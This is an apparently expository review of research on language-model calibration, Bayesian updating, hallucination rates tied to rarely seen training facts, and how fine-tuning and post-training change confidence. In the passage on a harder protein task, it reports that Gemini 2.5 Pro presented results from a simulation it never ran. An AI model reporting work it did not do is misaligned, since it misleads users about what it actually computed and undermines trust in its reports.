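Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, studied agents that choose which evidence to collect. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 40 animals without being given a list of candidates. The researchers asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal, combined those probabilities using Bayes's rule and compared the result with the model's own updated probabilities, which tested the model's consistency rather than its knowledge of animals.

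The other task used invented proteins. The prompt gave the prior probabilities, the formulas linking proteins to measurements and the results so far, so the correct posterior didn't depend on anything the model had learned about biology.

Five open models did poorly on both tasks when they had to answer without reasoning first. Each eventually gave the correct answer a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. In the twenty questions task, the weaker models' final accuracy was close to zero.

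In one example of the error, a measurement had a likelihood of 0.354 under one protein, 0.012 under another and almost zero under the other two. With equal priors, the first protein's probability should be 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B chose the right protein but gave it a probability of only 64.3%. With reasoning, it worked through the formula and got 96.7%.

Reasoning greatly improved the results of all three models that supported it. In the twenty questions task, Gemma 4 31B's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In the simpler protein task, the models' posteriors were nearly exact, and Gemma matched the ideal agent's performance.

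A harder version had no exact formula and required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but without a tool for running code, it reported results from a simulation it had never run. In one case it gave a protein 85% when the correct figure was about 26%. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a working simulation and gave 27%.

These gains show that models can do Bayesian calculations when a prompt supplies the necessary numbers. But the same models did badly when they had to answer at once, so the gains aren't evidence that their immediate token probabilities are Bayesian.

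Training can improve immediate answers. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. The original model matched an ideal Bayesian's recommendation about a third of the time, no better than guessing. A version trained on the user's true choices matched it 69% of the time, and a version trained on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations matched it 84% of the time.

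The last result partly reflects the scoring, because the model was trained to imitate the Bayesian. But Tsvilodub and colleagues found that this version's internal states contained more accurate information about the user's likely preferences. This may be because the true choice sometimes depends on preferences the earlier choices don't reveal, whereas the Bayesian's recommendation depends only on the available evidence.

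### Evidence in the prompt and facts from training

Predicting coin tosses almost perfectly shows that a model can learn from data in its prompt. If someone asks it for a stranger's birthday, the prompt contains no comparable data, so the answer depends on what the model learned in training. Even a perfect update can still give a bad answer if the starting probability is bad. Suppose a model gives the wrong founding year, 1874, a probability of 60% and the right one, 1847, 40%. If a user supplies evidence that favours 1847 by three to one, the correct new probability for 1847 is 67%. Had the model started at 10%, the same evidence would raise the probability to only 25%.

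*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that small networks can closely match Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but that this doesn't show that training itself updates a network's weights by Bayes's rule. The coin experiments are therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence in a stored fact reflects how much support that fact had in the training data.

Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for the probabilities of future events, without data in the prompt to derive them from. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. Across 30 sets of related questions, the models contradicted themselves more than half the time in almost every type of test. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemini contradicted itself in 10% of the sets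 and Gemma 4 31B in only one of the 30.

The test counted even small discrepancies, and sampled answers normally vary somewhat at random. Still, the improvement within a single chat suggests that the models became more consistent by using their earlier answers rather than a single stored probability. To find out how a model's confidence depends on the facts it saw in training, researchers need to control the training data as well as the prompt.

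## Experiments that vary how often facts appear in training

Kalai and Vempala's bound predicts that a calibrated model will fabricate more arbitrary facts as the singleton rate rises. Retraining a large model many times to check this would be expensive, so researchers have mostly used small or fine-tuned models. When they build the training data themselves, they know which statements are true and how often each one appears.

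### Film facts and biographies

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in February 2026, Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that a few facts had many copies and most had few. They then drew 10,000 training statements from the resulting pool. They could change the singleton rate by adjusting the distribution's shape, while keeping the amount of training data the same.

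Fabrication rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% of generated statements at a rate of 0% to about 50% at a rate of 100%. A perfectly calibrated model should fabricate nearly all the time when the singleton rate is 100%. The observed 50% is still compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate.

Missing facts caused only some of the errors. Once a bigram model has produced a genre, it draws the year from all the films of that genre in its data, so it can combine two true statements into a false one. This is a weakness of the model, like the trigram model's inability to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Miao and Kearns report that models with longer contexts fabricated less but still showed the same relationship.

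They then fine-tuned four older Transformers, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again led to less fabrication, as well as faster learning.

### Repeating a few examples

The bound subtracts miscalibration, so adding miscalibration might reduce fabrication. Miao and Kearns added it by repeating a small, random part of the training data. In the bigram models, counting 312 of 5,000 statements one extra time halved fabrication in some cases. Counting every statement an extra time had no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

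In one test on biographies, repeating 5% of them ten times in the last third of training cut fabrication by about 40%. The test used the smaller T5 model and a singleton rate of about 28%. Miao and Kearns report cuts of up to 62% with other settings, using 2.5 times the baseline compute.

A calculation shows how so little repetition could have such a large effect. Suppose that 1,000 training statements include 200 singletons, and that a calibrated model fabricates 20% of the time. Now suppose that 50 of the statements, ten of them singletons, are repeated so that each appears ten times as often. The data now contain 1,450 statements, including 190 singletons. A model that fits the altered data should fabricate about 190/1,450 of the time, or 13%. But it is miscalibrated with respect to the real source, because the repeated statements make up about a third of the altered data and only a twentieth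 of the original.

Miao and Kearns give a similar explanation, that repetition moves probability from uncertain statements to ones the model has learned well. In Das and Srivastava's terms, repetition lowers the innovation rate, whereas the guesser's miscalibration in the birthday example did not.

Miao and Kearns measured accuracy separately by having the models complete prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". After the repetition began, the error rate on these prompts dipped slightly and then levelled off. Without repetition, it kept falling slowly, but fabrication in free text stayed high. Repetition therefore didn't reduce existing accuracy, but it prevented some further improvement.

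The benefit may be small for someone who asks about a particular person. The model wrote more often about people who appeared many times in its training data, but it did not learn which birthdays it lacked. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might mention the repeated facts where they don't belong. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

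The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model. Late repetition reduced fabrication in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Early repetition reduced it by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models and did not change T5's final rate. Repeating examples at both stages helped neither type of model. Most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design, so its smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how much repetition would help them.

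The paper's introduction reports that fabrication fell significantly in six of eight settings. However, the significance test in its results section compares miscalibration, not fabrication rates, before and after the repetition. The test confirms that repetition changed the models' probabilities, but it is only indirect evidence that fabrication fell reliably.

Miao and Kearns don't treat the bound as an equation. A lower bound allows any higher rate of fabrication, and when they tried to estimate how much each term contributed, the answer varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The bound also includes miscalibration relative to the true source, which is unknown outside an experiment. They proved a version that uses the training data instead:

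$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}} - \text{allowances for sparsity and sampling}$$

Calculating $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ involves grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities and comparing each group's share of the training data with its share of the model's output. With 200 groups and 100,000 training statements, the extra allowance for sampling is about 0.027 at 99% confidence. With 10,000 statements, as in these experiments, it is about 0.085, so this version is too loose for precise predictions.

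### Singletons and scientific discovery

A true statement that is missing from the training data could be a discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues, whose theory adds a frontier of plausible unseen candidates, derived limits on the total rate of discovery. Let μ be the singleton rate, and let every candidate's chance of being true lie between α and β. Let ρ be the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. Leaving out miscalibration and sampling error,

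$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,\mu \;\le\; \text{expected discovery rate} \;\le\; \beta\,\mu$$

If the singleton rate is 20%, candidates have a 30–50% chance of being true, and half of the model's unseen statements are on the frontier, then between 3% and 10% of its output should be discoveries. Miscalibration widens this range in both directions. Strangers' birthdays have no frontier, so ρ is 1 and the lower limit is zero.

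Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI and Gemma 3 12B from Google. In the materials task, a model had to give the exact formula from a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure without the names of its atoms. The materials used for training came from a November 2024 version of a public database, and those used for testing first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

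A "singleton" here was a combination of elements that appeared in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, have the same combination, hydrogen and oxygen. The models first trained on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 with written reasoning from Claude Opus 5. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Singleton rate in training | Success with the crystal structure | Success without it |
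|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Most of the improvement came in the upper half of the range. The improvement was about as large without the crystal structure, so clues in the structure don't explain it.

In the genomics task, the models had to identify a single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce specified changes in its activity in three types of human cell. They trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 with reasoning. A sequence counted as a singleton if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other in the training set. Both models made steadily more discoveries as the singleton rate rose, whether they had one attempt or 16.

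The materials results fit the theory less well than the rising success rates suggest. The theory predicts that with more singletons, a model will produce more unseen statements, and so more discoveries and more fabrications. This happened when the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unused materials from the 2024 database. On the 2025 materials, however, 98–99% of its output was unseen at every singleton rate, so that share could hardly rise, and fabrications fell as discoveries rose. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the older and newer materials, which put the newer ones outside the theorem's scope. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the improvement in the table.

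To test whether the models made more discoveries simply because they saw a wider variety of chemistry, the researchers used training sets that always contained 10,000 examples from 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased as they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 40%, so the number of combinations can't be the whole explanation. But raising the rate also spread the examples less evenly across combinations. At 0%, every combination had two examples, while at 40%, 4,000 combinations had one example and 1,000 had six.

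Another test supports the role of calibration. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the reasoning examples three or five times instead of once, its calibration error increased with the singleton rate, but the number of discoveries no longer did. This measure of calibration compared how often the model gave an answer with how often that answer was right, so it was closer to answer calibration than to the generative calibration in the theorems.

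### Learning new facts in fine-tuning

Earlier research varied whether the facts in fine-tuning data were new to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 many questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and collected 170 answers to each. They classified a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

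The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple linear formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned. Each additional tenth of the set that consisted of learned unknown facts thus went with a loss of about 0.8 percentage points.

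The damage could be much greater for facts the model had previously stated consistently. Its accuracy on these facts fell to 55.8% after long training on unknown facts alone, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also helped. With equal numbers of known and unknown facts in the training set, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 43.0% right with early stopping. The model trained on the revised answers responded to 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, and right answers from 43% to 36%.

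Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. But they tested only one model, and later work found another cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer Qwen and Llama models, whose accuracy on facts they already knew fell by about 15 percentage points as they learned new ones.

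To find out why, the researchers taught a model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than four with the codes. If the cause were practice at answering without knowledge, or a shortage of memory, the codes should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

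Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. Penalizing departures from an earlier version's output probabilities reduced the accuracy loss from about 15 points to two, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

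Interference explains why a model makes errors about facts it once knew, but not how it responds to questions it could never answer. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), other research found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as they were trained to respond to unknown ones. That would explain why training on examples of "I don't know" helps.

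### Counting facts in real training data

None of these experiments measures how much of a large model's fabrication comes from singletons in its pretraining data. They use invented or narrow sets of facts, and most of the models had already learned from a lot of other text. Applying the bound to a real model would require the singleton rate of its whole corpus, which means identifying every fact in trillions of words and recognising when two passages state the same one. Missing a paraphrase can make a fact that appears twice look like a singleton.

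In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), Christoph, Ploner and colleagues trained eight small models on the English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both parts of each selected fact, such as "Boeing 747" and "Boeing". On multiple-choice questions, the models got 26–33% right for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79–89% for the rest. The researchers fitted a curve to estimate the best model's chance of being right, which was 12% for a fact with no such sentences and 19% for a fact with one.

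The counts are rough, since a sentence can mention Boeing and the 747 without indicating who made it. Still, the curve suggests one appearance is often too few for a small model to learn a fact. In the theory, the memorising algorithm gets every singleton right and errs only on facts it has never seen. A real network may also get many singletons wrong, so the singleton rate would underestimate its errors.

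Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, came closer to counting singletons. They studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and searched the pretraining corpus for names that appeared exactly once. The models' internal states distinguished rare facts with 84% accuracy, but their answers were right only 54% of the time. The gap was smaller in larger models. However, the search counted names rather than facts, and a fact about a famous person, such as the name of their primary school, may appear only once even if the person's name appears a million times.

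Good–Turing estimation works fairly well on real text, at least for short sequences of words. *Forking* (2026) used training counts to estimate how often a familiar context would be followed in new text by a continuation that never followed it in training. For bigram contexts that appeared once in training, the estimate was 70% and the actual figure was 79%. The estimates were also too low for more common contexts. A tendency for phrases to recur within a document would explain this, because the method assumes independent draws. If facts cluster in the same way, a singleton rate would underestimate how many are missing.

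The training data of commercial models are secret, so researchers have to use substitutes for frequency. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could say who wrote various academic papers and found fewer fabrications for papers with more citations, across models and disciplines. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a medical concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it.

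The medical result could mean that frequency matters little for this task, or that discharge summaries are a poor guide to what the models were trained on. Wikidata, a public database that researchers have used to identify rare facts, was a poor guide to one open pretraining corpus. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between how often names appeared in the two.

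## Measured calibration before and after post-training

Checking whether a model's confidence is justified requires a set of questions, the model's probability for each answer, and an answer key, but not access to the training data. The two best-known early studies, from Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, found that base models were well calibrated and that post-training made them less so. Later research has mostly confirmed this and has begun to show which parts of post-training are responsible and whether the damage can be reversed.

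### Lettered options

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. One example question is who the first president of the United States was, with the options "(A) Barack Obama", "(B) George Washington" and "(C) Michael Jackson". The researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter.

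Each answer to these multiple-choice questions is a single letter, such as "B", that can be written in only one way. The probability of the token is therefore the probability of the answer, and token calibration and answer calibration are the same. The format also meets the theory's condition that a model can predict its own answer before it starts to reply, because the first token is the whole answer.

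The largest model was well calibrated on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and on all the multiple-choice tasks in a large collection called BIG-Bench. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five worked examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter. Within BIG-Bench, the models were not noticeably worse calibrated on the tasks where they were less accurate.

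When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Twenty worked examples didn't help. A model can choose among named options by comparing them with one another, but to choose "none of the above" it must judge whether any of them is right. Good calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge a single claim without alternatives to compare it with.

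### "Is this answer true?" and "Do I know this?"

Kadavath and colleagues tested that ability more directly by showing the model a question with one proposed answer and asking whether it was "(A) True" or "(B) False". When the proposed answers came from existing tests and half were correct, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

Judging its own answers was harder for the model. It answered a trivia question, an arithmetic problem or a programming task, then gave a probability that its answer was true. Without worked examples, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonable, and answers rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped on short questions.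 These samples give the model some of the information that researchers get by sampling many replies and counting how often each answer appears.

A third test measured whether a model could predict its success before it proposed an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output to predict the share that would be correct. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two-thirds. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often much too low on other kinds of task. For example, a model trained only on trivia gave uniformly low predictions on a test where it had to supply the last word of a passage. Training on several kinds of task fixed this.

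The predictions responded sensibly to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although the researchers had trained the predictor only on questions without articles.

Such a predictor might learn which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones a particular model can answer. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability, trained on different data. The first model predicted an average 46% chance of success on questions that only it could answer, and 41% on questions that only the second could answer. The second model predicted 48% on questions that only it could answer, and 41% on those that only the first could. The predictions contained some information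 about the individual model, but they seem to have mostly reflected general difficulty.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of responses determine the reward. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. The two versions were about equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the rise in calibration error probably doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge.

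A model's calibration error depends on which of its probabilities one counts. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one of four options each time and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence in the chosen options is 20 points too high. Counting all four options reduces the average error to 10 points, because the 0% it gives each of the other three is only 6.7 points too low. OpenAI's plots use all four options, while Kadavath and colleagues' calibration errors use only the most likely one, so the figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

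### Sampled answers to open questions

Because people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory on open-ended ones. They ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

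The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1. Each prompt included five worked examples, which led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers grouped the replies by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. With 50 samples, the estimate for a single question is typically about seven percentage points too high or too low when the true share is 50%, but much of this noise averages out over thousands of questions.

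Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. This included models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated. Perhaps small models have trouble matching a letter to its option, a skill that open questions don't require.

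SimpleQA is a particularly demanding test because its questions were chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. This kind of selection can make a model look overconfident, as with TruthfulQA's filtering. The base models were still well calibrated, which suggests that they spread their probability over many answers when they couldn't reliably produce the right one.

The instruction-tuned versions were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. If a model answers each question the same way in all 50 samples, its confidence is always 100%, so its calibration error is the share of questions it gets wrong. A very accurate model therefore can't have a large calibration error from overconfidence. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relationship between calibration and accuracy among the overconfident models.

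Reasoning before answering made the models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems, as the theory had predicted it might. Base models became underconfident. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was nearly always right but often had only a modest majority. If 60% of attempts reach the right answer and the rest end in many different errors, the most common answer is right almost every time, but its confidence is only 60%. That 60% is still an accurate estimate of the chance that a single attempt is right, which is what matters to a user who sees only one reply. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on the harder ones.

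Nakkiran and colleagues also ran their proposed test of the mechanism, training a small add-on to predict a model's final answers straight away. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all three styles of reply to GSM8K questions. They then measured how far the predictions were from the models' actual answers on 2,000 new questions.

The cases with good predictions also had good calibration. Both were poor in the cases that involved reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This supports the theory, but all 15 cases come from one model family and one set of problems, and most of the pattern comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

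### One stage at a time

In theory, instruction tuning needn't harm calibration, because it still uses log loss, but preference training and reinforcement learning can. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, and their results fit this account. The base model and a version with only supervised instruction tuning were fairly well calibrated. A version that also had direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, was much less well calibrated.

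In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, whose developers have published a version from each stage of training. The researchers tested these versions on TriviaQA and defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. The calibration error was 0.163 after supervised tuning, 0.196 after preference optimization and 0.212 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base model was better calibrated than any of these versions, and most of the increase in OLMo 2's calibration error came from supervised tuning.

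The two results may differ because they use different measures. Average token probability depends partly on how a reply is worded. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", most of the words are predictable once the reply has begun. If the first five have a probability of 0.95 each and "Canberra" has 0.6, the average is 0.89. If the reply is just "Canberra", with the same probability, the average is 0.6. Training a model to write in a particular style can therefore raise its average token probability without changing its confidence in the answer. The share of sampled answers doesn't have this problem, so the Mistral comparison is the better test of the theory, though it covers only one family of models.

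Fine-tuning does not always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some question sets but improved on more.

The chat format, which labels each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's, could be another cause. Researchers had usually tested base models without it and instruction-tuned models with it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the format from that of instruction tuning by also testing instruction-tuned models with a plain prompt. The table shows the calibration error on MMLU.

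| Model | Base, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised the calibration error by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027, so the format accounts for a small part of the increase. The differences between models are much larger. Post-training barely changed the larger Llama model's calibration but left the smaller Gemma model very poorly calibrated, so the effect must depend heavily on how a developer carries out post-training. The Gemma and Qwen results also show that a low error in the base model does not guarantee a low error in the assistant.

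### Answers labelled as the model's own

The chat format has a larger effect when a model has to assess an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took MMLU questions and placed a proposed answer either in the user's message or in the assistant's earlier reply. They then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured its confidence by the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

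Every model was more confident in an answer presented as its own. On average, confidence rose by 16 percentage points on the first measure, 18 on the second and 27 on the third, while calibration error rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. The pattern was similar on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, a commercial model, whose confidence rose by 8, 11 and 22 points.

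The models had not chosen most of these answers. The researchers presented each of the four options for a question in turn as the assistant's reply, so at least three in four were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that models are more confident in any answer labelled as the assistant's, not that they recognise and favour their own conclusions. The wording of the prompts also varied slightly, which might account for some of the difference. In the percentage test, for example, the model had to rate "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

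Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly treat having given an answer as a sign that they were confident in it. This would make some sense if the models had really produced the answers. But the label adds no evidence about the question itself, and treating it as evidence resembles the self-delusion described earlier, in which a model's own output makes it more certain of a guess. The result is also the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, would produce, which is higher confidence in the users' answers.

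When asking a model for a confidence estimate, it helps to present its answer as the user's, which reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one of them is right. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% for answers labelled as the assistant's, and between 135% and 243% for those labelled as the user's.

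### Why post-training raises confidence

As noted earlier, a reward for correct answers pushes a model towards always giving its most likely answer. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *p* is the starting model's probability for an answer *y*, *r* is the expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is

$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

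Suppose a calibrated base model assigns a probability of 60% to one answer and 40% to the only alternative, so the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, post-training raises the probability of the first answer to 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. An answer that starts at 90% rises to more than 99.99%. A stronger penalty reduces the distortion, but any reward for being right raises the probability of the more likely answer above its chance of being right.

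Training may also reward confidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that the models that score responses during training tend to give confident ones higher scores, whether or not they are correct. They also cite Xiao and colleagues, who attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which training on people's preferences concentrates probability on one answer and neglects others that may be correct.

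These explanations don't cover supervised tuning, which has no reward. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) investigates whether a model's prior knowledge can cause poor calibration. According to Tan and colleagues' summary, it attributes the problem to overlap between the fine-tuning and pretraining data. If a model already knows most of the answers in its fine-tuning examples, it may become overconfident in the same way as the image classifiers described earlier. Tan and colleagues also mention another possible cause, which is that the model forgets what it learned in pretraining.

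### What post-training leaves intact

Some of these causes would change only how a model's uncertainty translates into probabilities, while others could destroy information about which answers are doubtful. The evidence mostly supports the first possibility, at least for the amounts of training that researchers have studied.

Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 99% into 86% and one of 90% into 71%. Raising the temperature never changes which option is most likely. So the assistant's probabilities still distinguished answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely, but they were too extreme. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning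 might cause distortions that a temperature can't correct. If training pushes the probability of every chosen answer to 100%, for example, no temperature can recover the differences in how likely those answers are to be right.

The formula above also suggests why a single temperature may be only a partial remedy. In the example with β = 0.1, a temperature of about 5.9 brings the 92% back to 60%, but it lowers the other answer to 85%, below its original 90%.

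Tan and colleagues tried instead to get better-calibrated confidence from the base model. In the simplest version, the assistant writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. Another version needs less computation because it uses only the base model's final layer. It takes the assistant's internal state just before each token, applies a linear transformation that makes it resemble the base model's state, and passes the result through that layer. Training the transformation requires questions but not their correct answers. The table compares the calibration errors of these methods for the final version of OLMo 2 7B.

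| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own probabilities | 0.212 | 0.440 | 0.446 | 0.247 |
| The same, with a temperature fitted to correct answers | 0.029 | 0.074 | 0.059 | 0.171 |
| Base model reading the assistant's answer | 0.027 | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.047 |
| Transformed internal state | 0.031 | 0.271 | 0.239 | 0.053 |

The last row is the strongest evidence that information about uncertainty survives post-training. For a new question, the transformation uses only the assistant's internal state, so that state must still contain information that distinguishes doubtful answers from reliable ones. The method also worked about as well on question sets outside its training data. A temperature fitted on one set transferred badly to others, raising the calibration error by 0.089 on average in tests with Llama 3.1 8B, because the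 right temperature depends on how often the model is correct.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a confidence measure can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and this ability, and lower is better. On TriviaQA, the assistant's probabilities scored 0.247. Fitting a temperature lowered this to 0.194, close to the base model's 0.195, so the assistant's probabilities were about as informative as the base model's once rescaled.

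On Natural Questions and SQuAD, even the base model's figures were more than 20 points too high on average. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are well calibrated, because average token probability isn't the probability of an answer. The base model may also give an assistant's phrasing a low probability because it would have worded the answer differently. That would lower the average for reasons unrelated to the facts, and might account for part of the improvement on TriviaQA. The share of sampled answers is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a base model's answers, though it requires many samples.

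### Questions that most text gets wrong

Most of these tests use questions that have agreed answers and that reliable sources tend to get right, so matching the text is nearly the same as matching the facts. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". Questions about towns whose founding dates most documents get wrong would separate the two.

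TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, is the closest of the tests discussed here to the example of the towns. Nakkiran and colleagues left it out of their experiments and would expect models to be miscalibrated on it, but Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base model was well calibrated on it when the prompt listed lettered options. These positions are compatible because a list of options makes a prompt look like an exam, and exam keys are more accurate than ordinary text. The list also includes the right answer, which the model might not have produced on its own. TruthfulQA is still an imperfect substitute for the towns, because a misconception that is common in conversation can be outnumbered by corrections in writing.

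Post-training may improve accuracy on questions that people often answer wrongly, even as it harms calibration elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI reported a large improvement after training with human feedback. The company did not check whether its post-training data included questions from the test. If the improvement is real, the people who rated the answers supplied judgements, missing from ordinary text, about which of the things people write are true. In that case, a base model can be better calibrated than the assistant built from it but less accurate about widely misreported facts.

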